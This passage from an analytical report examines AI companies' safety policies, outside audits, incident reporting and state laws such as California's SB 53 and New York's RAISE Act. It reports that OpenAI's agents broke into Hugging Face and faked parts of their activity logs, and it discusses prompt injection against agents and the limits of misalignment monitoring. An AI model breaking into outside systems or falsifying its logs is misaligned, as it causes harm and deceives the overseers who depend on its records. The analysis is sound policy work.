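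The cases show that failures like OpenAI's also happen at other companies and have varied causes. xAI's employee bypassed a review, Anthropic's instructions had a gap, and OpenAI's leaders went ahead despite unease that proved justified. Outsiders would need access to companies' ordinary records, including those of companies with no known incidents, to work out how often such failures happen.

### When companies change their own rules

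Outsiders can also compare what a company promised in its written policies with what it later did or changed. The table gives six disputed examples.

| Change | Company's reason | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report (March 2025) | The first release was experimental | Google broke a commitment it had signed in 2024 |
| OpenAI gives testers days, after allowing six months for GPT-4 (reported by the Financial Times, April 2025) | Automation has made testing more efficient | Competition is crowding out tests that need time |
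| OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards (April 2025) | It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and say so publicly | One company's carelessness now excuses another's |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk (2026) | It needs flexibility | It abandoned a promise when keeping it might have become costly |
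| Anthropic adds a separate "frontier compliance framework" | It needs flexibility | The new document is weaker and binds nothing about internal use |
| OpenAI dissolves its Preparedness team (reported August 2026) | Other groups have taken over the team's duties | Oversight of catastrophic risks is diluted |

Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing the dates of such revisions with new evidence and with rivals' releases. Timing alone can mislead, because a company that releases models every few weeks can hardly revise anything without a launch nearby. OpenAI published its April 2025 revision the day before it released its o3 model, for example, but that could be a coincidence. It also helps to ask whether the company applied the old rule to the model at hand before changing the rule, whether it replaced whatever it removed with an equally strong safeguard, and whether it can point to evidence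 that the old rule was wrong.

Shorter testing could pass this check. If automated tests find in three days what people used to find in three months, the change is an improvement. OpenAI could demonstrate this by using both methods to test a model with known faults and comparing the results. Shorter testing may not be harmless, though, because a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

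A late safety report is harder to defend as part of a company's learning process. Google's "experimental" model was available to the public, and people need a safety report most when they start using a model. A model's experimental status partly justifies a delay if only a few testers have access, but less so as the number of users grows.

Anthropic loosened its policy when it dropped its commitment to slow or stop in certain circumstances. The change could still be justified, because in several formal models of the AI race, restraint by one company does little to reduce the total risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the revision as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also points to decisions that made Anthropic safer at a commercial cost, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering requests related to biological weapons very strictly. Those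 decisions are evidence about the company's motives but weaker evidence about the policy, because a company that behaves better than its rules require can stop doing so without breaking them.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model looks more like learning. In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in OpenAI's policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting a safety rulebook it considered outdated. It could have used the rewrite to raise the threshold. Instead, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. However, OpenAI itself judged whether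 the new safeguards were strong enough for release.

A threshold is also less useful if a company can dispute whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. If an outsider recognises an early warning only months later, people have little time to prepare.

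The evidence about the Preparedness team is thin. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. According to the summary, OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and losing senior staff. Spreading the team's duties could be an improvement if safety specialists now work where engineers make decisions, but a loss if nobody now has catastrophic risk as their main job. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office that looked strong on paper but lacked authority, so the number of safety teams is a poor measure of oversight. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing who took over each duty, how many people work on it compared with before, and who can stop a launch.

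### What outside assessors could see

METR has assessed several of Anthropic's safety claims, with varying access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. Their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", was based entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

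Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

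Safety that depends on models' limited ability may not last. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. After a year at that rate, Anthropic's safeguards would have to prevent much of the harm that its models' limitations prevent now.

The November review of automated research drew on much more non-public information. Anthropic could still make redactions, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the missing information mattered. An earlier review by METR (2026) covered the same subject in Anthropic's February report. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report afterwards, and published both the original and updated reviews with an explanation of the differences. Outside scrutiny can therefore change how a company describes its risks, though an effect on the company's conduct is harder to show.

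Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks many of METR's people would have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing. The objection about authority is stronger than the one about social ties, because friendly reviewers can still report bad news, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, but no reviewer can make the company hand over a record it wants to withhold.

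Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, which would make such limits visible. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, their near-term goal for leading companies, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A review based on one company document would rank low on this scale, however skilled the reviewers.

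The proposal also deals with independence and with reports going out of date:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry.
- Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.
- A finding would lapse when the conditions it relied on changed, for instance after a major new release.

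Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, as some hospitals' surgical checklists did. Auditors are also in short supply. OpenAI is trialling embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and has set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with its employees. METR also reviews Anthropic and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. If so few organisations assess the leading companies, a blind spot at one of them could affect assessments across much of the industry. Demand for auditors will grow, since six companies agreed to hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

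Indexes cover more companies in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, produces the AI Safety Index by asking independent experts to grade companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, reports that 16 companies met an average of 53 per cent of their voluntary commitments, with scores from 17 to 83 per cent.

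Both rankings depend heavily on what companies publish. According to the wiki, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for securing their model weights, but a company could protect its weights well without describing how. A company that discloses more therefore gets a higher grade in an index but a worse record in a list of incidents. OpenAI shared the top grade about seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade may still have been right, since the other companies might be worse, but it isn't a forecast of conduct.

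Internal use of models is the hardest part to assess. At a September 2026 briefing, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that companies often had not put safeguards on the models they run internally. He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he named none (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards during tests that led to break-ins.

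Those admissions only partly support Chan. Companies deliberately turn off some safeguards in capability evaluations, but that practice does not show what happens when employees use the model for everyday work. OpenAI now says it monitors all internal use in which frontier models can operate tools. Anthropic's disclosure about unmonitored agents is closer to what Chan describes, but one case cannot show how often agents run unmonitored.

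### Users who stop checking

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argues that users and vendors of AI agents are going through the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA (quoted at length in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). A language model's output is unreliable because the model may ignore instructions, lose track of the context, or follow text that an attacker has planted in something it reads. Vendors nevertheless let models act on such output, and usually nothing bad happens. People then become less careful or stop checking altogether "because it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they wrongly conclude that their security is good because no attack has succeeded.

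Suppose 1 web page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and an agent obeys half of the planted instructions it reads. A user who lets the agent read 1,000 pages has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harm, and could easily take that as evidence that the agent is safe. If attackers later plant instructions in 1 page in 100, the same agent would obey about five of them over the next 1,000 pages. The user's clean record was mostly due to attackers' lack of interest. Attackers can plant more instructions once they notice that people rely on an agent, whereas an O-ring did not become more dangerous when people noticed that NASA relied on it.

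Users of Anthropic's coding agent often bypass its permission checks, and they hand over more control as they gain experience. But models also improve, so it may be sensible for users to check them less often. Removing a check that hardly worked also reduces safety very little. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, so an automated check could well be safer than asking them.

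The engineers Vaughan studied also had a written standard to depart from, whereas many users of AI agents never had one. Rehberger's argument therefore applies better to vendors, who choose the default settings and can measure how often an agent follows planted instructions. Vendors are learning if they give agents more freedom after those measurements improve, but Rehberger is right if they do so because customers are impatient and no disaster has happened yet.

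### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

On 18 November, OpenAI set out revised rules for its models from training to release. It now requires a model to pass a safety review before employees start using it in everyday work, and again before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

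The rules build on OpenAI's September proposal that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations, and OpenAI would like them eventually to become full safety cases. A team would have to argue that continuing is safe, whereas usually someone has to prove it dangerous.

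The central system behind OpenAI's 35-second halt is called Control Room. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. Stopping when a safeguard fails is a sound principle. The Bhopal plant did the opposite when it kept its dangerous chemical in the tank after its safeguards had gone out of service.

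The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI should therefore publish the full time from the first alert to the halt, with separate figures for nights and weekends. Unannounced drills would provide this data without an emergency. OpenAI would need about 300 successful drills in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the procedure fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

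Safety reviews are harder to test. If every model passes, the reviewers may be lenient, or the teams may have fixed the problems beforehand. OpenAI could publish how many reviews led to a delay, a change or a refusal, and whether approvals came more easily close to a launch. It could also occasionally plant a serious flaw in a safety case and count how often reviewers find it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new tests and closer monitoring. This shows that OpenAI will stop work in response to visible failures. Holding back a model solely because its safety case was weak, with a launch date approaching and no incident to point to, would be much stronger evidence that the new reviews have authority.

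The November rules also commit OpenAI to investigating every failed safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclosing incidents where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides. Outside assessors could check this process by comparing the proposed incidents with those OpenAI published. If the rules work, the number of published incidents may well rise at first, because monitoring covers more of the company's work and staff can more easily report what they see, but OpenAI should notice incidents sooner.

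## Resistance to regulation and what it changed

OpenAI wrote its November rules itself and can change them, including the rule on which incidents it publishes. A law would be harder to change. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have worked on laws for AI developers, often against opposition from companies and trade groups. The public record shows fairly well what legislators removed from their bills, but seldom shows who asked for each removal.

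### California's two bills

California's first attempt at regulation was Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down completely, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training (at least $10 million for any model covered), and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

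San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations eventually registered opposition to the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

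Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, the Wiener bill he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. His objection makes more sense as an argument for lighter duties, since a rule that covers the wrong models does less harm if it requires little of developers.

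SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The committee's analysis states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
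- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- let companies keep their assessments of risk from internal use out of public view.

The third change meant, for example, that companies have to report fewer thefts of model weights. The July 2025 draft required a company to report a theft that could lead to danger. After an amendment on 5 September, it has to report one only if somebody is injured or killed, by which time a warning is of little use.

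San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had requested the individual edits, and they said they couldn't answer. His spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. The committee's own words are good evidence that opposition changed the bill, but they don't link any particular deletion to a particular company.

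The remaining penalty of $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold, so a firm that compares the expected fine with the cost of a delay would hardly notice it. But SB 53 made an important change, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework now breaks the law. It can still loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

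### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite before signing the act that December, and she signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text of the rewrite, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original. The law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), describes the version legislators first passed.

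| | RAISE as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents that injure nobody | Reportable if they show a higher risk of critical harm, for example when an important control fails | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
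| In force | 90 days after signature | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Some changes strengthened the law. The rewrite lowered the threshold for a critical disaster from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. It also provides for a dedicated office, funded by fees on large developers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. The office opened a registration website on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

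Two legislators have already proposed a stronger law, introduced in late October and described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Under the bill, state-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices, developers would have to report significant increases in risk within 72 hours, and the state could limit the computing power a company uses when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

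### Whether the July breach was reportable

The laws' treatment of the Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on a definition. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, puts the threshold in both states at a risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion worth of damage to property. That is the definition of a catastrophic risk. The reporting duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is slightly wider and has four triggers, which New York copied:

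- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

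The breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth trigger could apply. It arguably did, because the outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But the trigger also requires showing that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The official's remark, as Mission Local quotes it, does not explain how the state weighed this.

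Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored RAISE, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. He said that after lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the final version "allows companies to hide events like this". OpenAI did not respond to Booth's request for comment.

Bores is probably right about the effect. The original definition included a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of a technical control, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. If Hochul had signed the original bill unchanged on 19 December 2025, it would have taken effect on 19 March 2026. The rewritten law does not take effect until January 2027, so New York had no reporting duty in force in July.

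His account of the cause is harder to check. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, but does not link each company to a clause. Another explanation is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, since the rewrite copies much of SB 53. But California legislators had narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, so lobbying there may have shaped New York's law either way.

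OpenAI's responders learned on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that counted as a critical failure of a control, the original RAISE would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face. A 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, by which time OpenAI had already linked its agents to the attack. A new state office would probably not have intervened within three days, but writing the earlier report might have made OpenAI's leaders examine the decision to restart the tests.

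GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven proposals that respond to gaps like these. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Companies would preserve specified data and make it easier to identify whose agent did something, a task that took OpenAI nine days in July. Regulators would test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan repairs, with a check that the repairs were completed, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

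Near misses are hard to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines one as an event that could have caused real harm but did not. Taken literally, that might cover thousands of minor events at a company that runs millions of tests, and reviewers who get too many reports will stop reading them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. A workable rule could name a few events that a company must always report, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission. OpenAI is writing a similar list for its own staff.

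Other developers may learn little even from reported incidents, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymous totals each year.

### Delay in Europe and deadlock in Congress

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so lobbying isn't the only explanation for the delay.

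The delay did not cover the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Constantin explains that Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. The experimental model behind most of the July breach was never on the market. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI, but European law does not require an independent investigation.

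In the United States, much of the fight is over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Later drafts offered federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. A bipartisan draft by two House members would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers. A Senate draft that September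 would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Whether pre-emption weakens safety depends on what replaces the state laws, and for how long. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* finds a flaw in another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would override named state laws including SB 53 and RAISE. The bill does not tie the override to its new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the state laws would still be overridden. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this. As of November 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

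The White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

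The Accord brings auditors in three years earlier than the clause that California deleted would have. But that clause would have been binding, while the Accord is voluntary and a company can leave it when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 could partly make up for this, because a company that writes the audits into its published framework would violate state law by skipping one.

### Opposing one rule and opposing all of them

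Critics of these bills often had different aims. Meta launched a political fund to resist regulation, according to San Francisco Public Press. That comes close to opposing AI rules in general. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. But Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which would be stricter than anything in SB 53.

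Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53 "unless amended". They objected to particular provisions, asking for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more time to investigate incidents, and stronger protection for trade secrets. One way to test whether an opponent would accept any regulation at all is to see whether it drops its opposition after getting what it asked for. Anthropic largely did so over SB 1047. The trade groups welcomed the amendments to SB 53 and stayed opposed, though several of their requests had not been met.

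Some companies have asked for regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without it companies might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. The race models would predict this from a company that wants to be careful but would be at a disadvantage if it were careful alone. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and others already followed, so the bill required little change from it. OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 after the July breach, when its position had become harder to defend. A company's support would be more persuasive if the rule would have delayed one of its own launches.

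A company's employees may disagree with its lobbyists. In 2026, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development.

### The case against regulation

The most serious objection to regulation is that legislators are writing rules before anyone knows what the rules should require. AI changes within months, while a statute may last for decades. A rule that requires the wrong test uses up the time of the few people who could have designed a better one, and may persuade the public that someone has dealt with the danger. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI.

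SB 53 supports the objection, because legislators chose a threshold based on deaths and damage, and the first major breach, less than a year after the law was signed, fell below it. But the threshold failed because it was too narrow, and a regulator with power to adjust definitions could correct such mistakes faster than a legislature. An earlier draft gave California's attorney general a limited version of this power, to adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed it along with the other provisions that opponents disliked. Opponents who call a law too rigid have a weaker case if they also oppose letting anyone update it.

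Regulation can also burden small firms and protect large ones, which can afford lawyers. There is good evidence for this. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. SB 53 avoids most of this burden through its revenue threshold, and San Francisco Public Press counts only five Bay Area companies that the law covers. The trade groups then objected to the exemption because a small developer can also build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Both objections are reasonable, but a legislature can't fully satisfy both.

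A third complaint is that companies will face fifty different state laws. The conflict is modest so far because New York copied California's definitions, and a company that reports within 72 hours normally meets both deadlines. Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The problem would grow if New York passed RAISE 2.0 and other states adopted different audit requirements. A federal law at least as strict as the state laws would then be a sensible solution.

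Opponents also fear that companies will write documents instead of making their systems safer. SB 53 sets no particular standard for a framework, so a company could write a vague one and comply with it fully. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined the bill, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The fear is well founded, because Ontario's hospitals reported almost complete use of the surgical checklist without a clear fall in deaths.

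Inspections can work better than paperwork. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator chose at random and inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent relative to the comparison group. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

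Because workplaces were chosen for visits at random, the result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of well-run and badly run firms. It doesn't rule out small job losses. The study also concerns common injuries and long-established rules, and BP's record at Texas City showed that fewer minor injuries don't necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster. For AI, the study supports sending someone to check which safeguards are running. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires such visits, though RAISE 2.0 would come closer.

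The last objection is that if regulation slows down a careful country, a careless rival may build the most powerful systems first, leaving everyone less safe. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. A rule that adds two weeks to each release uses up little of a six-month lead, while one that adds six months uses up all of it. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country, but weak against a duty to report a break-in within three days. There is hardly any direct evidence on this. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires so little that it would be a poor test of how stricter rules might affect a country's lead.

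### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was a response to this. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. NASA runs the system because people were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

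The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the aviation regulator. It can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. The regulator must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days. Courts can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight them. The board still depends on manufacturers' engineers, who take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best.

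Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send in. The reporting system also didn't prevent the crashes of the 737 MAX, an aircraft for which the regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing.

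Someone investigating an AI incident would also need records that don't exist in aviation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that AI incident databases rely mostly on public information and usually lack an agent's written reasoning. They recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give these to investigators on request.

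Confidential reporting would be harder to arrange for AI companies than for airlines. A pilot who reports to NASA is one among many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an incident may identify the company. Individual employees could still report in confidence to a neutral body. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves critical safety risks, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. A researcher who merely saw an agent do something odd, as OpenAI's staff did in May 2026, would have little reason to think they were protected.
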